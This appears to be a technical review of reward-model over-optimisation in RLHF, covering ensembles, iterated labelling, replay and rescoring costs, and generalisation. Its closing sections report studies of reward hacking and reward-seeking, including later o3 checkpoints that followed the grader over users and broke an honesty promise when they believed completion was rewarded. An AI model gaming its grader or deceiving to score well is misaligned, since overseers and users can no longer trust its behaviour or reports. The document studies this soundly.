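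An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score, so each added model means one more score to compute per output. Ensembles help when the models make different mistakes. But models trained on the same labels can all learn the same false rule, such as that longer is better, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Ackermann and colleagues note that ensembles make the reward more accurate but don't directly address the shift in the policy's outputs. They also cite Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

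Early stopping requires a way to tell when true quality has peaked. The formulas of Gao and colleagues locate the peak only once α and β are known, and estimating these requires gold scores. People could instead compare outputs from successive checkpoints, but measuring a win rate to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 comparisons, which costs $1,300 per checkpoint at $1.30 per comparison. Lambert describes a cheaper method, which is to split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, and use only one of them to train the policy. When the two models' scores diverge, over-optimisation has probably begun. However, each model learns from only half the labels, and the check misses any mistake both models share.

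Baldo and colleagues try to correct specific mistakes during training. A language model periodically examines the policy's recent outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model appears to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every output. The method allowed longer training and gave better final results, even compared with retraining the reward model on the discovered habits, but it requires a language model to judge every output.

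## When should new labels be bought, and what becomes of the old ones?

New labels are worth buying when the policy has changed so much that the reward model can no longer rank its outputs reliably. The old labels are usually still worth keeping. In a small simulated study, a reward model trained on every label so far did better than one trained on only the newest batch. Stored scores go out of date whenever the reward model changes, but an ordinary scalar reward model can replace them with little compute. The best public records of how often developers collect labels come from two Meta projects, one of which collected them weekly and the other roughly monthly.

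### Label, refit, train again

Iterated training adds new human judgements in each round. The current policy generates pairs of responses, people label them, and the developer refits the reward model and trains the policy against the new version. Refitting a reward model on old labels, or on the policy's unlabelled outputs as in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), adds no human judgements.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, proposed collecting new labels on the outputs of improved policies, under the name "iterated online RLHF". An early policy produces few very good responses, so a reward model trained on its outputs is least reliable at high scores, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those scores. A better policy produces pairs of good responses, and training on labels for those pairs helps the reward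 model make finer distinctions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but naturally expensive and slow.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version in which each new label is added to a growing dataset, and the reward model is the one that best fits all of it. This treats labels from the first round as just as good as labels from the last.

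### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether it is. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had already learned to imitate good answers. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. A new reward model, starting from the same pretrained network each time, learned from the labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings had eight random seeds, and each seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU.

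The table compares three ways of treating the labels from earlier rounds. In all three, the policy was reset to the supervised model at the start of every round.

| Labels used in round four | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1,000 | Much better than round one at high KL divergence |
| Sample from all four batches | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest batch only |
| All four batches | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

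In round one, gold scores fell below zero for policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By round four, they stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

The first row is the cleanest evidence for labelling the current policy's outputs. The reward models in rounds one and four were trained on the same number of labels, and each was used to train a policy from the same starting point, so the main difference was which policy had generated the labelled responses. This setting had only four seeds, though.

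Keeping every label also meant training on four times as many, and Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to this increase. The second row is a better test of whether age matters because it compares equal numbers of labels. A mixture of old and new labels did at least as well as new ones alone, so the old labels were not inferior in this experiment. One likely reason is that a restarted policy again produces the kinds of output that the early labels cover.

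The benefit of extra labels may be unusually large at this scale. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than chance, and the first reward model here was trained on half that number. A developer who already has 200,000 labels would probably benefit less from adding more.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every setting. Part of this over-optimisation was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold model's, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

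Theory also doesn't guarantee that the rounds will converge. The process reaches a stable point when refitting the reward model to the outputs of the policy it just trained gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only a little. Wolf and colleagues point out that training with PPO doesn't generally meet this condition.

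They also tried keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods did better than using only the newest reward model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of keeping every label, but they required four scores for each response in round four.

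### Where the next policy should start

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most robust choice. When the policy continued from the end of the previous round, it over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The long training had also made its outputs less varied, which left it less to learn from.

A compromise is to start part of the way back, by interpolating between the weights of two earlier versions:

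start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · end of round k−1

This improved the average every round, particularly with the larger reward model, but it couldn't rescue the seeds that had over-optimised badly.

The OCRM experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since those policies gained from a KL penalty measured from their latest version. But Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001) and let policies run far past the point of collapse. Continuing from the last policy may be fine if each round stops early enough, and restarting protects against having stopped too late.

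Meta's pipelines also restart training from an earlier model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, describes starting each new version from the base model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained starting from Llama 3.1 70B.

A restart needn't waste the earlier samples. Llama 2's developers generated several responses per prompt and trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. At first they used only samples from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also learned from the best samples of all earlier rounds, which the report says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. This method reuses past trajectories without importance weights, because the model imitates the old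 responses regardless of their probability under the old policy.

### Why scores expire before labels

Old labels stay valid when the reward model is refitted, but stored scores go out of date. All the scores can even shift up or down together, because training fixes only the gaps between them.

Suppose the old reward model gave a stored response A a score of 2.0. The refitted model would give A a score of 7.0, and it gives a new response C a score of 6.5. If the trainer groups A's stored score with C's new one, the mean is 4.25 and the advantages are −2.25 for A and +2.25 for C. Training then pushes the policy towards C, although the refitted model scores A higher, and importance weights can't correct this error. If both scores came from the refitted model, the advantages would be +0.25 for A and −0.25 for C.

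*PEBBLE* dealt with the problem in simulated robotics in 2021. Christiano and colleagues had avoided replay in their 2017 work because on-policy methods cope better with a changing reward. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel kept the replay buffer and updated its scores instead:

1. The robot first explores without any labels, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. All of this experience goes into the buffer.
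2. At regular intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips from the buffer.
3. Three small reward networks learn from all the comparisons so far.
4. The program recomputes the reward of every stored step, including those from the exploration phase.
5. The policy trains on batches from the rescored buffer until the next set of comparisons.

On a four-legged walking task, the teacher gave 1,400 labels in batches of 70, and the program rescored its whole buffer after each batch, 20 times in all. Performance on that task was much worse without rescoring.

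PEBBLE used 400 to 1,400 labels for walking and running, and 2,500 to 50,000 for robot-arm tasks. A script with access to the true reward supplied these labels. In a few demonstrations, the researchers gave the labels themselves, using 50 to teach a one-legged robot a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg.

Researchers still use full rescoring for control problems. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) recomputes all stored rewards whenever its reward model changes, and *CoRe* (2026) does the same with preferences from a vision-language model. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors to PEBBLE that focus on using fewer labels, for example by pairing trajectories from different policies to increase the contrast. Published examples with a language model as the policy are hard to find.

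### What it costs to rescore a buffer

PEBBLE's reward networks had three layers of 256 units, so rescoring past trajectories took very little compute. For a language model, the saving depends on the judge. The table uses the earlier budget of 640,000 responses from a small self-hosted policy.

| Judge | Rescore stored responses | Generate and score new ones | Saved by rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
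| Scalar reward model | $26 | $103 | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, writing 1,000 tokens | $1,440 | $1,517 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | $22,600 | $22,700 | 0.3% |

With a judge that writes out its reasoning, most of the money goes on judging, and keeping the old responses saves almost nothing.

With a single-pass reward model, rescoring old trajectories saves more time than money. *RELACE* (2026), a method for training language agents, computes the probability of each action in finished trajectories, which takes a single pass, as scalar scoring does. This took 6.85 seconds per training step, while generating the trajectories took 49.16 seconds. If a reward model also took 6.85 seconds, rescoring old trajectories would take about an eighth of the time needed to generate and score new ones.

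Rescoring also avoids waiting for the longest responses to finish. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang and colleagues measured 1,453 tokens a second on hardware generating 24 responses at once, but 103 on hardware with one response left.

The trainer also knows the length of every stored response and can batch responses of similar length. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) found that this affected scoring speed more than the choice of software did. On a laptop graphics card, a small reward model scored 10 responses a second in batches of eight padded to a common length, and 54 a second when each batch held responses of similar length. Scoring 640,000 responses would take about 18 hours at the first speed and a little over three at the second.

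The trainer could save more reward queries by rescoring a response only when it next draws that response from the buffer. With GRPO's group baseline, it would have to rescore the response's whole group.

Rescoring updates the scores of stored responses but not their text. If training restarts from the supervised model, the stored responses come from a distant policy and importance weighting can't use them. Under the bound that Ma and colleagues use, 640,000 stored responses at a distance of 20 nats are worth less than one fresh sample. Rescoring therefore suits a policy that keeps training while its reward model changes, as in PEBBLE. This may be one reason it is rare in language-model training, where developers often restart.

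### One purchase, regular batches or continuous updating

The cheapest option is to buy no new labels and use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for language models, does this with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. During training, it also tracks the score on prompts outside the training set. This can show whether the policy has overfitted to the training prompts, but not whether it is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, because the same reward model scores both sets of prompts.

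A developer with money for 20,000 labels could buy them all at the start or in four batches of 5,000, for $26,000 either way. Buying in batches would add three rounds of policy training, which would cost about $300 for generation and scoring at the small-model prices above, plus the cost of the gradient updates. Refitting on all the labels after each batch also means processing 50,000 pairs in total instead of 20,000. These added costs are small compared with the cost of the labels, so the main drawback of batches is the delay.

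Updating after very small batches of labels is practical only if the reward model continues from its previous state. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels. Refitting from scratch each time would mean processing about 3.1 million pairs to use 20,000 labels. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches because updating a language model takes a lot of computation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does update continuously when training a model to write critiques. In each iteration, it refits a reward component on examples that have human critiques, then uses that component to score examples that have none.

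Buying labels in regular batches is the best-documented choice, and it fits the weekly deliveries of labelling companies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that both Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 followed a weekly cycle. For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, which would cost $1.8 million at $1.30 each. Lambert counts 14 batches, which fed five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new version, the developers gathered labels on the latest model because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of output. They also kept about 1.5 million older public comparisons in the training data. These did no visible harm, and the developers hoped they would make the reward model harder to exploit.

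Nie and colleagues measured how fast accuracy falls. They refitted their reward model on all the data so far each time a new batch arrived, then tested every version on every batch. These are the results for labels on finished conversations from 2024:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
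| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was far less accurate on the next batch than on those it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The first column shows that adding new labels didn't make the reward model less accurate on the old ones.

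A slowly changing policy can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy would then fall further each month, but the September model did as well on the December batch as on the October one. Each batch probably had its own peculiarities, such as its mix of prompts. If some test pairs were also in the training data, the accuracy figures for familiar batches would also be too high.

Prompts age along with responses, because a prompt in a chat includes the earlier conversation, which an older model helped to write. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions, then gave the two results to different groups of users. The recent prompts raised their measure of how deeply people engaged by 10.6%. (Engagement was the project's goal, and it isn't the same as quality.)

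A developer could also buy labels when a warning sign appears, rather than on a fixed schedule. On user traffic, the reward model scored responses from the twelfth version of Meta's character model higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On internal test conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% after release. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation and aim for about 60%. That limit is based mainly on one failure, but it is easy to check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses another signal, updating its written scoring criteria when they stop distinguishing between the policy's responses.

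The most direct check is to label a few fresh pairs and see how often the reward model agrees. Several people should judge each pair. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on single judgements, training had raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy had risen from 66.8% to 71.0%. At $1.30 per judgement, three judgements on each of 300 pairs would cost $1,170. If the annotators agreed as often as InstructGPT's did, about 177 pairs would be unanimous, enough to measure accuracy to within roughly seven points. That would reveal a 15-point fall like the one in October, but not a small one. For training, one judgement per pair worked as well as three.

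### When the labels themselves go out of date

Nie and colleagues say their old labels stayed useful because they changed the labeling guidelines as little as possible. They didn't test this by changing the guidelines, but it makes sense, since labels made under conflicting instructions train a reward model toward opposite preferences.

In their own project, the twelfth version used far too many emojis, and the team responded partly by revising the annotation guidelines. Suppose the response with more emojis wins in 70% of 80,000 old labels and 30% of 20,000 new ones. It then wins in 62% of the combined data, so the reward model still learns to reward emojis. Counting each new label four times only lowers that share to 50%, which is neutral. The developer would do better to find the old pairs that differ mainly in emojis, drop them or have them labelled again, and keep the rest.

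A newer reward model can help find outdated labels. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which trains reward models for images and text, sorts old pairs by how strongly the current reward model agrees with their labels. It reverses the half of the contradicted labels with the strongest disagreement, then drops any pair on which the model and the label still disagree. This method was designed for noisy labels, and using it on ageing ones is risky because, if the reward model learned mostly from old labels, its predictions will follow the old standard and the corrections will be discarded.

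Discarding all the old labels is reasonable when new ones are free. *CAFE* (2026), which trains search agents, rebuilds its preference data each round from the latest trajectories because feedback on earlier ones may lose relevance. Its labels come from whether the agent succeeded, so it needs no annotators, but replacing the data each round would be wasteful if each label cost $1.30.

Guidelines change on a known date, so a developer who records which version each label followed can later find the labels affected by a change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production teams repeatedly revise their safety policies along with their preference data. Users' tastes, however, change without notice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) built a test set from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and proposes repeating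 the collection to keep up with new models and changing preferences. But new votes would come from different voters judging different responses, so they couldn't show how much tastes had changed. Asking people today to judge a sample of the old pairs would show this. If they agreed with the old labels about as often as two annotators working at the same time agree with each other, the labels would not be out of date.

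## Do preferences learned from few or reused samples generalise?

A reward model is fairly reliable on outputs similar to those people compared, and much less reliable on others. Policies trained on few labels or with replay have mostly performed well on the new prompts and measures researchers tried, but few of those tests involved people's preferences. It is less clear whether such policies follow their users rather than their grader. In one long training run, later versions of a model increasingly followed the grader over users, but nobody seems to have checked whether replay strengthens or weakens this tendency.

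"Generalise" can mean three things here. A reward model generalises if it ranks new outputs as people would. A policy generalises in one sense if its improvement carries over to prompts outside its training set, and in another if it has learned to do what its users want even when its grader rewards something else. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, a policy that has become good at working out what its grader rewards could do well on new prompts but still fail to do what its users want wherever the grader is wrong.

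### What the labels leave open

Suppose an early policy answers questions and cites only real sources. One reward function gives a point for each real source, and another gives a point for each source, real or invented. Both give the same score to everything this policy writes, so they predict the same choice on every labelled pair. No number of labels on those pairs can show which function is right.

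Later the policy starts inventing sources. Response A cites two real sources, while response B cites one real and four invented. The first function scores them 2 and 1 and predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. The second scores them 2 and 5 and predicts B 95% of the time. If one person chooses A, that label shifts the odds by a factor of about 15 in favour of the first function. Even a million labels on the early outputs could not do this, and replaying those outputs can't expose the problem, because both functions score them correctly.

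Theorists call this a matter of coverage. One way to measure it is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the labelled outputs:

C = max π(y | x) / π_data(y | x)

Choosing the best of 16 outputs can make an output at most 16 times more likely. Training a policy with β = 0.1 can make a rare output about 22,000 times more likely if it scores one point above the rest, so the policy can end up often producing outputs that the labels barely covered.

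In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO, which learn only from stored pairs, need data that cover every policy that training might produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs coverage only of policies near the starting one.

An example with three possible answers shows why. The starting policy gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. People compared only A with B, and DPO's loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 74.25%, B 24.75% and C 1% meets this condition, but so does one that gives A 3%, B 1% and C 96%. Their losses are equal because no comparison included C. Their KL divergences from the starting policy are about 0.13 and 4.3 nats, respectively, and a handful of fresh samples would reveal the difference. Song and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, HyPO, which learns preferences from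 the stored pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty. It requires extra samples but no extra labels or reward-model scores.

Coverage doesn't fully explain the gap between online and offline training, however. Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) by training an offline policy on the pairs that an online run had generated, in shuffled order. The offline policy had the same coverage as the online one but still did worse. Their offline policies were also better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferable, but worse at writing good responses.

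This result is mildly discouraging for replay, because training on a full record of a run's outputs did not work as well as sampling new ones as the policy changed. But the experiment used no fresh data, whereas most replay methods mix stored outputs with new ones.

### A high benchmark score doesn't ensure good training

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark of responses that other models have already written. *RewardBench 2*, which Saumya Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, consists mostly of questions where a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

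RewardBench 2 scores were good predictors of how well a reward model would choose the best of several finished outputs, but weaker predictors of how well PPO training would work. When the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, the trained policy could be much worse, even if the reward model scored highly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than simply download that reward model.

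Coverage is a plausible reason, since the benchmark's responses are fixed while PPO keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. A reward model from the policy's own family was probably trained on more outputs like the ones the policy will write, although shared pretraining might matter as well. Either way, using someone else's reward model removes the need for new labels but makes it less certain that its scores will hold for this policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measures its reward-model gains on the same benchmark, so they don't show how well those reward models would work in PPO.

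A reward model that predicts most people's preferences can also be wrong for a particular task. Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO, their method for image generators, with training on PickScore, a reward model learned from 584,000 preference pairs. PickScore raised the success rate for one blue rose in a vase from 35% to 71%, and it also helped with the cat and the narcissus. For mountains seen from a train window, the rate went from 41% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance, while HERO reached 99.5% with 512 labels from one person. They suggest that people generally prefer a landscape without a window in the way. Collecting more of these general preferences would not have fixed the problem.

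### How the policies did on new prompts

Many of the label-saving results were measured on prompts not used in training. Asghari and colleagues, for example, measured their tenfold saving on held-out prompts, although these came from the same source as the training prompts.

HERO is a harder case because it trains on a single prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues trained one model to avoid nudity on the prompt "sexy". On 14 other prompts likely to produce unsafe images, 87.0% of its images were safe, compared with 57.5% for the original Stable Diffusion. In another test, one person had trained a model to produce green mountains and another person had trained one to produce snowy mountains. Each preference carried over to pictures of a hiker on a hilltop.

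These are encouraging results for so few labels, but both tests also reused the starting noise saved from training. Noise that once produced a snowy mountain may well produce another, so it isn't clear how much the model had learned. For the mountain preferences, the paper shows sample images but reports no success rate. Hiranaka and colleagues say that transfer happens in some cases and to related prompts, which seems right.

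For replay, the best evidence on measures outside the training objective comes from OP-GRPO. Zhang and colleagues scored their image models with five automatic measures, none of which supplied the reward on the two tasks below. The figures are for the best version from each run:

| Measure | Original model | Objects, Flow-GRPO | Objects, OP-GRPO | Text, Flow-GRPO | Text, OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
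| Aesthetic score | 5.31 | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.85 |
| ImageReward | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PickScore | 22.18 | 22.37 | 22.42 | 22.54 | 22.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.45 |

Training to place objects correctly made the images slightly less attractive, and training to write legible text lowered image quality more. Replay barely changed either side effect.

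The intermediate results suggest that side effects depend on how far training has gone, though there are too few measurements to be sure. On the object task, Flow-GRPO's ImageReward was 1.37 when its task score was 0.68, and had fallen to 1.12 when its task score reached 0.95. OP-GRPO was in between, with an ImageReward of 1.21 at a task score of 0.88. Replay gets a policy to a high task score sooner, and side effects seem to appear sooner too.

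Zhang and colleagues also tested the object-placing models on T2I-CompBench++, a broader set of prompts about colours, shapes, numbers and positions. The original model averaged 0.489, the best Flow-GRPO version 0.573 and the best OP-GRPO version 0.579. The gap of 0.006 between the best versions is too small to be the clear advantage for replay that they claim. The intermediate versions differ more, at 0.520 for Flow-GRPO and 0.557 for OP-GRPO. (The paper prints 0.567 for OP-GRPO, but the six category scores average 0.557.) About half of the best OP-GRPO version's improvement was in two-dimensional spatial layout, where the score rose from 0.283 to 0.550. Its score for non-spatial relations barely changed, from 0.312 to 0.319. The policy had generalised to new prompts that required the skills it was trained on, but not much beyond them.

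When PickScore supplied the reward, the other four measures also improved, and OP-GRPO finished slightly ahead on all of them. This is some evidence of generalisation, but three of the four are models of people's taste in images and may make the same mistakes as PickScore. Nobody seems to have asked people to judge how a policy trained with replay on a learned reward model handles an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Even for efficiency, *ReFlow* describes the earlier analysis of replay as limited in scale and scope.

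### Does replay keep outputs varied?

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike. One measure of their variety is entropy, H = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero if the policy always gives the same output. If a policy chooses between two equally good answers, its entropy is 0.69 nats when it gives each half the time and 0.33 nats when it gives one 90% of the time.

Fresh samples can reinforce this narrowing. If answers A and B are equally good but the current policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, A appears in nine updates for every one with B. Outputs from an older policy that gave each answer half the time would contain five times as many examples of B.

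Importance weights remove most of this benefit. The weight for B is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the weight for A is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so B's share of the total weight falls back to 10%. An exact correction makes old data behave on average like fresh data, including its lack of variety. If replay preserves variety, part of the reason must be that practical corrections are incomplete. This follows from the formula, but measuring how much it matters would take an experiment.

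The evidence for text is mostly indirect. Arnal and colleagues found that replay improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts more than the chance of solving it on a single attempt. This difference reflects variety. For example, a policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same 50% average as one with an even chance on every problem. Given eight independent attempts per problem, the first still solves 50% of them at least once, while the second solves 99.6%. *RLEP* also cites an earlier replay framework that made generated text more diverse while speeding up training, and another method that returns to promising points from early in training to preserve exploration.

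Very old data can have the opposite effect, as when Liang and colleagues' model stopped reflecting on its answers. A buffer's selection rule also matters. OP-GRPO keeps at most one trajectory per prompt, which stops a few prompts from filling the buffer, but the policy then trains repeatedly on one image for a prompt that may have many good ones. The paper's main results include no measure of variety, so we can't tell from them which effect was stronger.

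Whether a model solves a problem at least once is also a poor measure for preference training, which usually has no single correct answer. Hiranaka and colleagues measured variety more directly, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of images in a batch. HERO's images were slightly less varied than the original model's, and variety could decline further with more training. HERO reuses starting noise rather than whole trajectories, but the risk is similar. When every new image started from noise close to that of the single best one, training was less stable early on, and the final success rate on the cat task was 70.8% instead of 75.0%.

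Few studies have directly measured entropy under replay. This gap matters for preference training because a less varied policy produces fewer informative pairs for people to compare, so the next round of labels may improve the reward model less.

### When the grader and the users disagree

A policy can do well on every new prompt for the wrong reason. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right, where its designers had always put a coin, and kept running right when they moved the coin. A language model may likewise learn to aim for high scores from the automated process that grades its outputs, such as a reward model, rather than for what users want. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the outputs which aim the model has learned.

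In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour followed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows these beliefs.

They instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked one way of writing code and that users liked the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The gap is

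gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method must teach a model the opposing preferences of two parties. In early trials, a model that had learned only one party's preferences tended to attribute them to everyone else. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style and attributed that preference to the leadership too. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please.

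Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users and the developer. Their preferences between the other parties changed little.

They also gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

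| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column, the model also read that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The later version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the striking result is how honest it became once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended on what it thought would score well.

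This was a single run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking.

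Reward-seeking differs from the over-optimisation described earlier. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that went in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without having any concept of one. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a test only because a grader would probably notice. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments could have over-optimised as the boat did, and a falling gold score wouldn't show whether a policy had any concept of what was scoring it.

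### Training for a long time against one scorer

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, if training was diverse enough.

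A rough calculation of mine would be too simple for a real model, but the arithmetic behind the idea is easy to follow.

Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and a strategy becomes 1% more common with each update on which it earns reward. After 1,000 updates in that environment, the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead split evenly across 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows on only ten updates. Reward-seeking grows on all 1,000 and ends up about 1.9 times as common as any one trick. This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true.

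Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research tested replay, and the o3 run used automated graders for coding tasks rather than a reward model trained on people's preferences, so applying their work to preference training is speculative.

If the o3 trend did carry over, a long run against one fixed reward model would cause a problem that testing on held-out prompts can't detect. A policy that had learned what the reward model scores highly would do equally well on new prompts, because the same model scores them. The prediction about variety suggests that adding more kinds of prompt wouldn't necessarily help, and might make the problem worse.

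Replay could increase or decrease reward-seeking. It allows more updates for the same generation budget, and in the o3 run reward-seeking increased with more training. But if a developer uses replay to train longer on fewer distinct prompts, the training is less varied, which should favour narrow tricks over general strategies such as reward-seeking.

Refitting the reward model on new labels is a good way to correct its mistakes about new outputs. For example, a policy that relied on invented sources would lose its advantage once the reward model learned to penalise them. But refitting may do little about reward-seeking, because a policy that had learned to infer what the current reward model scores highly would adapt to the new one.
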